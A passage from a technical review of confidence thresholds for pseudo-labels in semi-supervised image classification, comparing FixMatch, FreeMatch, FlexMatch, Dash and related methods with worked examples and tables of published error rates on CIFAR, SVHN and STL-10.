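| Random | 58.17% | 68.01% |
| Near cluster centres | 76.65% | 82.95% |

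These accuracies are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 16 points in the first row and about 5 in the second, so neither gain from the extra labels is certain. Choosing better images to label made a larger difference.

When the labelled images came from near the cluster centres, about 71% of the extra labels were correct. They were more accurate than the network's own predictions at first, but limited its accuracy later. Wen and colleagues therefore dropped them after 7,000 of about a million training steps in their main CIFAR-10 experiments. With 40 labels instead of ten, their full method reached 94.35% accuracy, no better than ordinary FlexMatch at 94.86%.

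### Training on the labelled examples first

The simplest precaution is to warm up the model on the labelled examples alone. Arazo and colleagues did this for ten epochs. Lee gradually increased the weight of the pseudo-label loss, which has a similar effect without a separate phase.

The labelled data limit how accurate the first pseudo-labels can be after a warm-up. In benchmark results listed by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *SST*, a network trained only on labelled CIFAR-10 images has an error of 16.10% with 4,000 labels, 56.24% with 250 and 77.18% with 40. After a warm-up on 40 labels, more than three-quarters of the pseudo-labels would be wrong if a threshold did not remove some of them.

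A longer warm-up does not solve this. Wang and colleagues tested a method that begins with a warm-up, and they limited that phase to 2,048 steps because the network otherwise overfitted. With 40 labels and 64 labelled images per batch, the network sees each image about 3,300 times even then. It may become very confident about unlabelled images too, without having learned enough to classify them correctly.

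### Fixed and rising thresholds

A fixed high threshold delays pseudo-labels automatically, because more examples pass as the network becomes confident. The two-class model from earlier shows how strong this effect is. Its slope β sets how confident the classifier is at a given distance from the boundary, and β = 2 is calibrated. The table compares a fixed τ of 0.95 with a threshold equal to the classifier's average confidence:

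| β | Average confidence | Coverage at τ = 0.95 | Label error | Coverage at average confidence | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.6% | almost 0% | – | 47.0% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 73.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 51.3% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 59.9% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 64.5% | 6.4% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

The average-confidence threshold accepts about half the examples from the start, when the fixed threshold accepts almost none. It then rises from 0.64 to 0.92, but coverage still grows and label error doubles. Keeping coverage at 47% would require a threshold of 0.989 by the time β reaches 4. A rising threshold can therefore filter out fewer labels if the network's confidence rises faster.

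All four classifiers in the table have the boundary in the best place, but a new network usually does not. Suppose that β = 1 and the boundary lies at *x* = 1, so that the classifier assigns half of class B to class A. The average-confidence threshold then accepts 52% of the examples, and the label error is 12%, about three times as high as with the correct boundary. The fixed threshold accepts 9% of the examples with a label error of 1%, but 99% of its labels are for class A. A strict threshold can therefore exclude nearly all the wrong labels and still leave the network with a very unbalanced training set.

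FreeMatch uses a threshold close to the average confidence. With *C* classes, the update rule is

$$\tau_0 = \frac{1}{C}, \qquad \tau_t = \lambda\,\tau_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{c}_t$$

where $\bar{c}_t$ is the average confidence on the unlabelled batch at step *t*, and λ controls how slowly the threshold follows it. Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 0.9 and the average confidence rises by 0.1 at each step:

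| Step | Average confidence | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1/10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.100 + 0.1 × 0.30 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.120 + 0.1 × 0.40 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.148 + 0.1 × 0.50 | 0.183 |

The threshold starts at 0.1, and the largest of ten probabilities cannot be lower than that, so practically every prediction passes at first. A larger λ prolongs this phase because the threshold moves more slowly towards the average confidence. With λ = 0.999 and an average confidence that stays at 0.60, the threshold reaches 0.42 after 1,000 steps and 0.60 after about 5,000, still very early in a run of a million steps. The exact value of λ hardly matters, since the error stayed between 4.90% and 5.03% as Wang and colleagues varied it from 0.9 to 0.9999.

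They justify this rule by arguing that a low threshold speeds up learning while the network is unsure and a higher one later removes wrong labels. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) still explains FreeMatch this way.

Wang and colleagues tested the rising global threshold without the per-class scaling described in the next section. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the average error over three runs was 6.06%, compared with 7.47% for a fixed threshold of 0.95. The improvement is probably real but modest. Scaling a fixed threshold by class instead gave a lower error of 5.13%. With 250 labels, even the full method, which combines both, did no better than FixMatch (4.88% against 4.86%).

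These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they don't show any later decline in accuracy. This makes them a poor guide to confirmation bias.

On SVHN, Wang and colleagues found that starting with a low threshold stopped the network from separating the digits into clusters, so they added a warm-up on labelled data only and kept the threshold between 0.90 and 0.95. FreeMatch's threshold on that dataset is therefore almost the same as FixMatch's.

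### A cut-off based on the loss

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Dash*, select pseudo-labels by their loss instead of their confidence. After a warm-up on the labelled data, they calculate the average labelled loss, $\hat{\rho}$. The network then trains on an unlabelled image only if the cross-entropy between its pseudo-label and the prediction on the strongly augmented view is at most

$$\rho_t = 1.0001\,\gamma^{-(t-1)}\,\hat{\rho}$$

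With γ above 1, this limit falls over time and the selection becomes stricter. In the experiments, Dash accepts every pseudo-label for the first ten epochs. It then divides the limit by 1.27 every nine epochs until the limit reaches 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95. If $\hat{\rho}$ is 1, the limit initially corresponds to a probability of 0.37 and reaches its final value around epoch 127 of 1,024.

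The limit's starting value depends on the length of the warm-up. After a long warm-up, the network would have memorised its labelled images and its labelled loss would be close to zero, so the limit would start at 0.05, with no gradual tightening.

Measuring the loss on the strong view also changes which images the network learns from. In the earlier example, the network labels an image cat with 97% confidence but gives cat a probability of only 0.40 after heavy distortion. FixMatch accepts this image, but Dash rejects it once the loss limit falls below the image's loss of 0.92. By the end of training, the network gives every accepted label a probability of at least 0.95 on the strong view, so the gradient on that label's logit is at most 0.05. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also excludes the images the network could learn most from.

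Xu and colleagues followed the accepted labels on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels. Dash accepted many more wrong labels than FixMatch at the beginning and fewer after several epochs, and it also accepted more correct ones. Its final error was lower as well, but later comparisons by other groups are less favourable. The table shows average error rates for FixMatch and Dash, in that order:

| Dataset and labels | Xu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Benchmark in Zhao and colleagues |
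|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 13.81%, 13.22% | 7.47%, 8.93% | 12.66%, 9.29% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 5.07%, 4.56% | 4.86%, 5.16% | 4.95%, 5.16% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 48.85%, 44.76% | 46.42%, 44.82% | 45.38%, 47.49% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 28.29%, 27.18% | 28.03%, 27.15% | 27.71%, 27.47% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.96%, 3.03% | 3.81%, 2.19% | 3.37%, 5.26% |

Dash has the lower error in all five rows of the first column (CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels), three of the second and two of the third. If its schedule helps in general, the effect is too small to detect reliably in three to five runs.

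The speed of tightening also seems to matter little. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 4.85% at γ = 1.01 and 4.82% at γ = 1.3. If $\hat{\rho}$ is 1 and the limit falls every nine epochs, the slower schedule still accepts probabilities as low as 0.72 at the end of training, while the faster one requires at least 0.95 after about 120 epochs.

Xu and colleagues also prove that Dash converges, but they assume that the wrong labels come from a fixed distribution. In practice the network produces the wrong labels, and they change as it learns, so the proof does not cover confirmation bias.

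### Starting again with better labels

Changing the threshold does not remove what a network has already learned from wrong labels. *Curriculum Labeling* (Cascante-Bonilla et al., 2021) therefore resets the weights before each round of self-training. This erases the memorised mistakes, but the network can learn them again from any labels that are still wrong.

*Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023) describes a method that selects a share of the unlabelled examples instead of using a fixed confidence threshold. The first round takes the most confident *r*%, and each later round takes a larger share until none are left. The confidence cutoff can therefore change between rounds, which fits the warning by Amini and colleagues that the best threshold may differ in every round. The selection is also less sensitive to overconfidence, because if every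 prediction becomes more confident but the ranking stays the same, the method selects the same examples.

Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues reached 94.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and 68.87% on ImageNet with 10% of the labels. FixMatch scores slightly higher on both, at about 95.7% and 71.5%, though the training set-ups differ. The method works, but these results do not separate the effect of the restarts from that of the growing share of pseudo-labelled data.

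Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *KD-FixMatch*, give a more direct test of a better start. They train one network with FixMatch to the end and keep its pseudo-labels if their confidence is at least 0.80 and they agree with a clustering of the images. A second network then trains with FixMatch from the beginning. It uses its own label for an image when its confidence reaches 0.95, and otherwise the first network's label if there is one. These are average accuracies over five runs:

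| Dataset | Labels | FixMatch | KD-FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 84.96% | 87.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 95.69% | 96.18% |
| SVHN | 400 | 70.20% | 76.01% |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 89.91% | 91.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 57.72% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 82.74% | 83.53% |

The second network is better in every row, and the gain is larger when labels are scarce and the first pseudo-labels are worst. But KD-FixMatch takes more than twice as long to train as FixMatch, and the experiments do not include FixMatch trained for that long, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

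Zhao and colleagues also wait for a trained network before setting the thresholds. They argue that FreeMatch reinforces early mistakes because it updates its threshold at every step, even while the network is still inaccurate. Once the network has converged, their method sets a threshold for each class by averaging the predicted probabilities above a cut-off such as 0.5 and multiplying the average by a constant. If the probabilities for cat were 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, the average of the first four would be 0.835. With a constant of 1, the method would accept the first two as cats. The next round trains on the accepted labels together with the true ones.

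On ImageNet with 100,000 labels, Zhao and colleagues' method reached 64.42% accuracy after three threshold updates. FreeMatch reached 59.43% with over a million updates, and FixMatch reached 56.34%. All three used the same type of network without pretraining, but their training recipes differed. Zhao and colleagues also took the FreeMatch and FixMatch results from the FreeMatch paper, where Wang and colleagues say that their ImageNet training was too short. The five-point gap between Zhao and colleagues' method and FreeMatch therefore does not show that updating thresholds less often is better.

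The method did much worse on SVHN with 40 labels. Its error was 29.41%, or 23.18% for a version that also updates pseudo-labels during each round, compared with 3.37% for FixMatch, which did not start from a pretrained network as this method did. Waiting for a network to converge helps only if the converged network is reasonably accurate. With so few labels the first network was probably poor, and there were only a handful of rounds in which to improve it.

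### Tightening or loosening the error limit

The methods so far change several things at once. Vishwakarma and colleagues isolated the order by changing only the permitted label error, ε, in their learned-score method. They divided 25,000 training steps into five equal stages. One schedule tightened ε from 0.4 through 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 to 0.01, and the other used the same values in reverse. The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

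| Schedule | FixMatch, CIFAR-10 | FreeMatch, CIFAR-10 | FixMatch, CIFAR-100 | FreeMatch, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening, 0.4 to 0.01 | 91.11% | 91.09% | 65.78% | 66.13% |
| Loosening, 0.01 to 0.4 | 35.38% | 30.48% | 19.56% | 24.80% |
| Constant, 0.05 | 92.69% | 93.10% | 69.10% | 68.76% |

Both schedules spend the same time at each value, so the difference between them comes from the order. Allowing many errors at the end severely reduced accuracy, while allowing them at the start reduced it by only about two to three points compared with a constant 0.05. The gap between the two schedules is far too large to be noise. The three loosening runs of FixMatch on CIFAR-10 averaged 35.38% with a standard deviation of 29 points, so even the best of them cannot have been above about 77%.

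The size of the collapse is hard to explain. After 20,000 steps with stricter thresholds, the CIFAR-10 network should have been fairly accurate, so accepting every pseudo-label should have given a label error well below 40%. As with the constant thresholds, the damage might be smaller in ordinary FixMatch, which trains for much longer.

The results for tightening the limit do not support a loose start either. With FixMatch, tightening did about as well as a constant ε of 0.10. But the starting limit of 0.4 is very loose, and training may have kept using wrong pseudo-labels stored under it. A schedule that began at 0.10 might have done better.

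Curriculum labelling can be consistent with these results even though it accepts more examples in each round. Its coverage can grow without a higher label error if each new network is more accurate than the last, whereas the loosening schedule raised the permitted error itself.

### Keeping old pseudo-labels

FixMatch normally drops an image as soon as it no longer passes the threshold. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested what happens when the network keeps the last accepted label instead. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the average accuracies were:

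| Method | Old labels discarded | Old labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 90.08% | 67.62% |
| FreeMatch | 92.26% | 85.40% |
| FixMatch with learned score | 92.80% | 92.69% |
| FreeMatch with learned score | 91.80% | 93.10% |

Keeping old labels lowered plain FixMatch's accuracy by more than 22 points. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that the early labels were too inaccurate to reuse. When a network's prediction for an image changes from one class to another, its confidence often falls below the threshold during the change. Ordinary FixMatch doesn't train on the image during that time, but the version that keeps old labels still trains on the previous one, which pushes the network back towards its mistake.

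Keeping old labels made no clear difference with the learned score, presumably because fewer of them were wrong. It did raise coverage early in training, but the version that didn't keep old labels caught up.

A low confidence threshold early in training can do limited damage, partly because a mistake need not last if the network can later drop the wrong label and has enough steps left to learn a better one. Saving pseudo-labels to disk to avoid recalculating them may therefore be risky, since the file may preserve the worst labels of the run.

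### Whether the threshold should start low

Advocates of a low initial confidence threshold claim that the network learns faster and ends up more accurate. The evidence for faster learning is mixed. On STL-10 with 40 labels, Wang and colleagues found that FreeMatch accepted more images early on and improved faster than FixMatch. However, FreeMatch also has class-specific thresholds and a loss term that encourages varied predictions, and either could explain the difference.

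Dash also had high coverage in the same experiment, but it failed to learn properly for the first 100,000 steps, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the high coverage. Its final error was still similar to FixMatch's (34.52% against 35.97%), so on this dataset a loose early threshold slowed Dash down but did not clearly worsen its final result.

The best evidence that a low starting threshold improves final accuracy is FreeMatch's global threshold, which cut error by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. The SVHN problem is evidence against it, as is Vishwakarma and colleagues' tightening schedule, which did worse than a constant strict limit. MTSSL's extra wrong labels after starting at 0.3 are also slight evidence against a very low start. A low starting threshold is therefore worth trying when labels are scarce and a fixed threshold accepts almost nothing, but it is not a safe default.

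The evidence on late training is much clearer. None of these experiments found a benefit from allowing more label error at that stage, and the only direct test ended in collapse. A higher threshold may not prevent collapse if confidence is also rising, as in the two-class model, so coverage and held-out accuracy are better guides than the value of τ.

It makes sense to begin with a short warm-up on labelled data only and a fixed threshold of about 0.95, and to record coverage over the first few thousand steps. If coverage is growing and every class is receiving some labels, there is little reason to lower the threshold. If coverage stays near zero, a lower threshold can get training started, preferably with a hand check of a small sample of the accepted labels. The threshold should then rise as the network becomes confident. If accuracy has already stalled or fallen, training a new network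 on the best labels so far is likely to work better than continuing to train the old one.

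## Giving each class its own threshold

Networks learn some classes sooner than others, so a single high threshold can accept many examples of the easy classes and very few of the hard ones. FlexMatch and FreeMatch lower the threshold for classes that the network seems to be learning more slowly. This often improves accuracy when labels are scarce, but on SVHN, where some digits are much more common than others, FlexMatch more than doubled the error.

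### How one threshold starves a class

The ten animal pictures from the first section include four foxes, more than any other animal. At τ = 0.95, the network trains on three dog labels, two cat labels and no fox labels. Each training step on a cat or dog label also lowers the fox logit, and only the labelled foxes raise it. Fox predictions therefore remain too uncertain to pass the threshold.

Wang and colleagues show that one threshold can favour a class even when both classes are equally common. In the two-class model, suppose class B has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, while the classifier keeps the same slope, β = 2. Fewer of B's examples then lie far from the boundary, where confidence is high. Per 1,000 examples, a threshold of 0.95 gives class A 159 labels and class B 90, and a threshold of 0.99 gives them 49 and 3. At 0.80, B gets more labels than A. Raising the threshold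 therefore makes the labels more unequal only at high thresholds in this example, whereas Wang and colleagues state that it always does.

The effect can be large in real training. *FlexMatch*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, compares FixMatch and FlexMatch on CIFAR-10 after 200,000 steps. FixMatch was 56.35% accurate and still classified about half of the classes poorly. FlexMatch was 94.29% accurate, which was higher than FixMatch's accuracy at the end of training.

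### How FlexMatch sets the thresholds

Ideally, Zhang and colleagues would multiply τ by the network's accuracy on each class, so that a class with 60% accuracy would get a threshold of 0.57. But measuring accuracy throughout training takes time and needs extra labelled images. FlexMatch counts confident predictions instead, on the assumption that a class with few of them is hard to learn:

1. Count the unlabelled images that the network assigns to class *c* with a confidence above τ. Call this number σ(*c*).
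2. Divide it by the largest such count, which gives β(*c*), a number between 0 and 1. (This β has nothing to do with the slope in the two-class model.)
3. Apply a curve that pulls intermediate values down, and multiply by τ.

$$\beta(c) = \frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_k \sigma(k)}, \qquad \tau(c) = \tau \cdot \frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)}$$

An image then contributes to training if its confidence exceeds the threshold for its predicted class. The counts still use the original τ, so they exclude images that pass only because a threshold was lowered.

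Suppose there are 15,000 unlabelled images in three classes and τ is 0.95:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions, σ | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Divided by the largest, β | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After the curve, β/(2 − β) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

The fox threshold doesn't filter out any fox predictions, because it is below one third and the highest of three probabilities that add up to 1 is always at least one third. With three classes, this happens to any class whose count is less than about 52% of the leading class's. This cutoff falls to 19% with ten classes and 2% with a hundred.

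The curve makes low thresholds common. A class with half the leading count gets a threshold of 0.32, and a class needs 97% of the leading count to reach 0.90. Zhang and colleagues chose this shape so that thresholds would move little early in training, when the counts are unstable. Of the three shapes they tried, this one gave the lowest error.

Because a network may at first put most images in one class, Zhang and colleagues also add a "threshold warm-up", which changes the denominator:

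$$\beta(c) = \frac{\sigma(c)}{\max\big\{\max_k \sigma(k),\; N - \sum_k \sigma(k)\big\}}$$

*N* is the number of unlabelled images, so the second term in the braces is the number of images that have not yet had a confident prediction. In the example it is 5,000, the same as the count for cat, so the warm-up is just ending. If the counts had been 500, 400 and 100, the denominator would have been 14,000 and all three thresholds would have been below 0.02.

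The name "warm-up" is misleading because this one lets in practically all pseudo-labels, while most warm-ups hold them back. It reduced the error by about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and by about one point on CIFAR-100 with 400.

### Gains on most datasets and harm on SVHN

Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times with τ = 0.95. The table shows the average error at the best checkpoint of each run:

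| Dataset | Labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 4.86% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 28.03% | 26.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 22.20% | 21.90% |
| STL-10 | 40 | 35.97% | 29.15% |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 6.25% | 5.77% |
| SVHN | 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% |
| SVHN | 250 | 2.02% | 6.59% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 1.96% | 6.72% |

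The largest gains come with four labels per class. The 6.5-point gain on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the standard deviations across runs, which are 0.8 and 1.6 points. The similar gain on STL-10 is less certain, because both standard deviations are about 4 points. With more labels, the two methods usually perform similarly.

On SVHN, FlexMatch is worse than FixMatch at every label count, and its error is about the same with 1,000 labels as with 250. The gap is larger at the end of training than at the best checkpoints. With 1,000 labels, the median error over the last 20 checkpoints was 12.90% for FlexMatch and 2.06% for FixMatch. FlexMatch therefore lost accuracy it had reached earlier, as you would expect if it was learning from wrong labels.

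Class-specific thresholds do not remove the need for a high τ. Wang and colleagues tried five values on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels:

| τ | FixMatch error | FlexMatch error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.76% | 18.84% |
| 0.50 | 16.29% | 14.16% |
| 0.75 | 15.61% | 6.08% |
| 0.95 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| 0.98 | 8.01% | 5.40% |

Lowering τ to 0.75 hurts FlexMatch much less than FixMatch, but at 0.25 FlexMatch does far worse. τ also determines which predictions FlexMatch counts as confident, so when τ is low, those counts are a poor measure of what the network has learned.

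Thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99 performed about equally well in the earlier experiment, which used 250 labels. The FixMatch column shows that with 40 labels, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 doubled the error, so the range of thresholds that work well is probably narrower when labels are scarce.

### A small class can look like a hard one

Zhang and colleagues attribute the SVHN result to unequal class sizes. A digit with fewer images can never match the largest class's count, even when the network recognises it well, so its threshold stays low and admits wrong labels throughout training. As evidence, they report that the training loss fluctuated most for the classes with low thresholds. FixMatch avoids the problem because its threshold is fixed at 0.95, and SVHN is easy enough for most correct predictions to pass it.

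If class *c* has $n_c$ images and the network confidently recognises a share $r_c$ of them, the count is roughly $n_c r_c$. A low count can therefore come from a small $n_c$ or a small $r_c$, and FlexMatch lowers the threshold in the same way for both.

The 1,000 confident fox predictions in the example could arise in two ways:

- **Foxes are hard.** There are 5,000 images of each animal, and the network confidently recognises only 20% of the foxes. A lower threshold could add up to 4,000 correct fox labels.
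- **Foxes are rare.** There are only 1,000 foxes, and the network already recognises all of them confidently. Every label that a lower fox threshold adds is then wrong, because no foxes are left to find.

On a ten-class dataset, a perfectly recognised class with a third as many images as the largest class gets a threshold of 0.19. This threshold filters out very little because the lowest possible confidence is 0.10, and more training won't raise the threshold.

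*SequenceMatch* (2023) and *MarginMatch* (2023) give much the same explanation. *MarginMatch* lists an error of 8.19% for FlexMatch with 40 labels, identical to Zhang and colleagues' figure, so it is probably the same result rather than a replication.

Unequal class sizes do not always hurt FlexMatch, though. On ImageNet, where classes have between 732 and 1,300 images, it reduced the error from 43.66% to 41.85%. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 150 times as many images as its smallest, and FlexMatch had an error of 29.5%, against 31.2% for FixMatch. The smallest classes in that test also had few labelled examples, so they were probably hard to recognise, and lower thresholds may have helped the network find more of their images. SVHN's digits are easy to recognise even with few labels, so its small classes had less to gain from lower thresholds.

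The type of pseudo-label may also matter. Zhang and colleagues added the same class thresholds to UDA, which uses soft pseudo-labels and a τ of 0.8. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the error rose only from 1.89% to 2.02%. The thresholds were probably at least as low as in FlexMatch, so low thresholds alone may not explain the harm. Soft labels push uncertain predictions less strongly towards a single class, which could have limited the damage.

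A simple remedy is to set a lower limit on class thresholds. Zhang and colleagues found that a limit of 0.5 slightly improved performance, and suggest that it keeps out wrong labels early in training. They left it out of FlexMatch to avoid adding another setting. They mention it in their tests of the curve but report no result for it on SVHN, so it is unclear whether 0.5 would be high enough there. In the example, the limit would raise the fox threshold from 0.11 to 0.50, which would still admit many uncertain predictions.

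### Class scaling in FreeMatch

FreeMatch replaces the count of confident predictions with the average probability that the network gives each class. This running average, $\tilde{p}_t(c)$, covers the weakly augmented unlabelled images and follows the same update rule as FreeMatch's global threshold. The class threshold is

$$\tau_t(c) = \frac{\tilde{p}_t(c)}{\max_k \tilde{p}_t(k)}\;\tau_t$$

where $\tau_t$ is the global threshold, which follows the network's average confidence.

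Suppose the average probabilities for cat, dog and fox are 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22, and the global threshold is 0.85. The class thresholds are then 0.85, 0.73 and 0.45. They are less extreme than FlexMatch's because uncertain predictions also contribute to the averages, and no curve lowers them.

This rule has the same weakness with small classes. If the network recognises every image perfectly, $\tilde{p}_t(c)$ equals the class's share of the data. A class with a third as many images as the largest would then get a third of the global threshold, or 0.32 if the global threshold were 0.95.

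On CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size, class scaling accounts for most of FreeMatch's advantage. With 40 labels, adding the global threshold to class scaling reduced the error only from 5.13% to 4.92%. Combining the global threshold with FlexMatch's scaling gave an error of 8.40%, with a standard deviation of 2.49 points. This may be because the global threshold starts low, so early mistakes enter FlexMatch's counts.

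A large count can also mislead, because it may include images from other classes. On STL-10 with 40 labels, FlexMatch gave two classes the full threshold of 0.95 even though the network still confused them with other classes.

### The fairness term

FreeMatch also adds a loss term intended to stop the network from neglecting some classes. For the accepted images in a batch, let $\bar{p}$ be the average prediction on the strongly augmented views and $\bar{h}$ the share of pseudo-labels in each class. Let $\tilde{p}$ and $\tilde{h}$ be running averages of the predictions and pseudo-label shares for all unlabelled images. FreeMatch divides each average prediction by the matching share and rescales the results to add up to 1:

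$$a = \text{norm}\!\left(\frac{\tilde{p}}{\tilde{h}}\right), \qquad b = \text{norm}\!\left(\frac{\bar{p}}{\bar{h}}\right), \qquad \ell_f = -H(a,b) = \sum_k a_k \log b_k$$

The division accounts for batches that happen to contain more of one class. If 70% of a batch's pseudo-labels are cat and the average cat probability is also 0.70, the ratio is 1. A class with 30% of the labels and an average probability of 0.30 has the same ratio.

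Wang and colleagues say the term keeps each batch's average predictions close to the overall class distribution, but the sign in their formula gives it the opposite effect. If *a* is (0.5, 0.5), the loss is −0.69 when *b* is also (0.5, 0.5) and −1.20 when *b* is (0.9, 0.1), so minimising it favours the unequal predictions. A loss that encourages balance would normally have the opposite sign.

The experiments do not show whether the term helps. On CIFAR-10 with ten labels, FreeMatch's average error over three runs fell from 10.37% to 8.07% when the term was added, and FlexMatch's fell from 13.85% to 12.60%. The standard deviations were between 4 and 12 points, so either difference could easily be due to chance.

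Zhang and colleagues also tested a more conventional balancing loss, which pulls the average prediction in each batch towards equal class shares. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, this loss reduced FixMatch's error from 7.47% to 7.16%, while per-class thresholds reduced it to 4.97%. Balancing the average predictions is evidently not a substitute for accepting more examples of the slower classes.

### Conflicting results for FreeMatch on SVHN

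Wang and colleagues report an SVHN accuracy of about 98% for FreeMatch at every label count. With 250 labels, Vishwakarma and colleagues measured only 92.90%, well below FixMatch. Their training set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Vishwakarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FreeMatch accuracy, 250 labels | 98.03% | 92.90% |
| FixMatch accuracy, 250 labels | 97.98% | 97.57% |
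| Training steps | about 1,049,000 | 145,000 |
| Special settings for FreeMatch on SVHN | Labelled-only warm-up; thresholds kept between 0.90 and 0.95 | None described; default settings |
| Model reported | Best checkpoint on the test set | Chosen with a separate validation set |

The shorter training probably explains only part of the gap, because FixMatch lost just 0.4 points under the same conditions. FreeMatch might need more time, but the special settings are a more likely cause. If the limits of 0.90 and 0.95 apply to the final class thresholds, as Wang and colleagues' wording suggests, those limits nearly disable class scaling. In that case, the 98% accuracy isn't evidence that lower class thresholds are safe on SVHN.

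Without those limits, FreeMatch's accuracy is close to the 93.41% that FlexMatch reached with 250 labels. Both results vary considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 2.76 and 2.29 points. When Vishwakarma and colleagues replaced FreeMatch's thresholds with their learned score but kept its fairness term, accuracy rose to 96.65%, which suggests that the thresholds caused most of the loss.

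It is harder to tell which low thresholds hurt FlexMatch on SVHN. Wang and colleagues' special settings address low thresholds early in training, which could cause trouble even if every digit were equally common. Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to small classes whose thresholds stay low until the end. FlexMatch has both problems on SVHN, since its warm-up also admits nearly all pseudo-labels at first. Training on a version of SVHN with equal class sizes would help separate the two causes.

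### Checking before lowering a class threshold

Comparing a class's confident predictions with all its predictions can help show whether the class is hard or merely small. If the network labels 1,050 images as foxes and 1,000 of them pass a threshold of 0.95, lowering the threshold can add at most 50 labels, many of which may be wrong. If it labels 5,000 images as foxes and only 1,000 pass, lowering the threshold can add up to 4,000. This check needs no true labels, but it misses foxes that the network labels as dogs, so a class with few predictions may still be hard.

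The labels between the old and new thresholds are worth checking by hand separately. Suppose a class has 1,000 accepted labels with an error of 1%, and a lower threshold would add 100 more, half of them wrong. The overall label error would rise to only about 5.5%, far below the 50% error among the new labels. Checking a random sample of the added labels would quickly reveal the problem.

A lower limit on the class thresholds is sensible in either case. It should be well above one divided by the number of classes, or it will filter almost nothing. If a fixed threshold of 0.95 already accepts most examples of every class, there is little reason to lower it for any class. Class-specific thresholds are most promising when the classes are about equally common, labels are scarce and some classes receive almost no pseudo-labels.

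## Correcting for unequal class sizes

In many datasets some classes are far more common than others, as when a hospital has many more healthy scans than scans of a rare disease. The most common classes are called head classes and the rarest are called tail classes. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. A network trained on imbalanced data tends to miss tail examples, and its pseudo-labels then make the training data even more unequal. Most remedies depend on knowing or guessing how common each class is in the unlabelled data.

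### How one threshold loses a rare class

Suppose the unlabelled data contains 10,000 cats and 100 foxes, and a network makes these invented predictions:

| True class | Cat, confidence 0.95 or more | Cat, below 0.95 | Fox, below 0.95 | Fox, 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (10,000) | 8,500 | 1,199 | 300 | 1 |
| Fox (100) | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

At τ = 0.95, the network trains on 8,530 cat labels and 11 fox labels. The imbalance ratio is 100 in the data but about 775 among the accepted labels. Label error is only 0.4%, so measuring it alone would not reveal the increased imbalance.

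Now suppose we lower the fox threshold enough to accept every fox prediction. This adds 40 foxes but also 300 cats, so 301 of the 351 fox labels are now wrong, even though only 3% of the cats have a fox label. The overall label error is still only 3.7%.

Two measures describe this better than label error. The precision of a class is the share of its predicted labels that are correct, and its recall is the share of its true examples that the network finds. If the threshold accepts a share *r* of the tail class with the correct label and a share *e* of the head class with the tail label, then

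$$\text{tail precision} = \frac{r}{r + \gamma e}$$

where γ is the imbalance ratio. Here *r* is 0.5, *e* is 0.0301 and γ is 100, so precision is 14%. To reach 90% with the same recall, the network could mislabel at most five of the 10,000 cats.

Training on these labels strengthens the network's bias towards cats. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* tracks this bias with a solid-colour image. The image contains nothing to classify, so the prediction shows which classes the network favours regardless of the input. On CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal classes, this prediction moved towards the unequal class shares during FixMatch training. The prediction for a black image is useful to log during training because it takes almost no compute and needs no labels.

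### How far to trust tail labels

Real tail predictions can be much more accurate than the fox predictions in the invented example, most of which are wrong. In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100 and labels for 10% of the images. On a test set with equal class sizes, recall was 98.5% for the largest class and only 8.4% for the smallest. However, precision for the smallest class was 97.7%, so the network's few predictions of that class were nearly always right.

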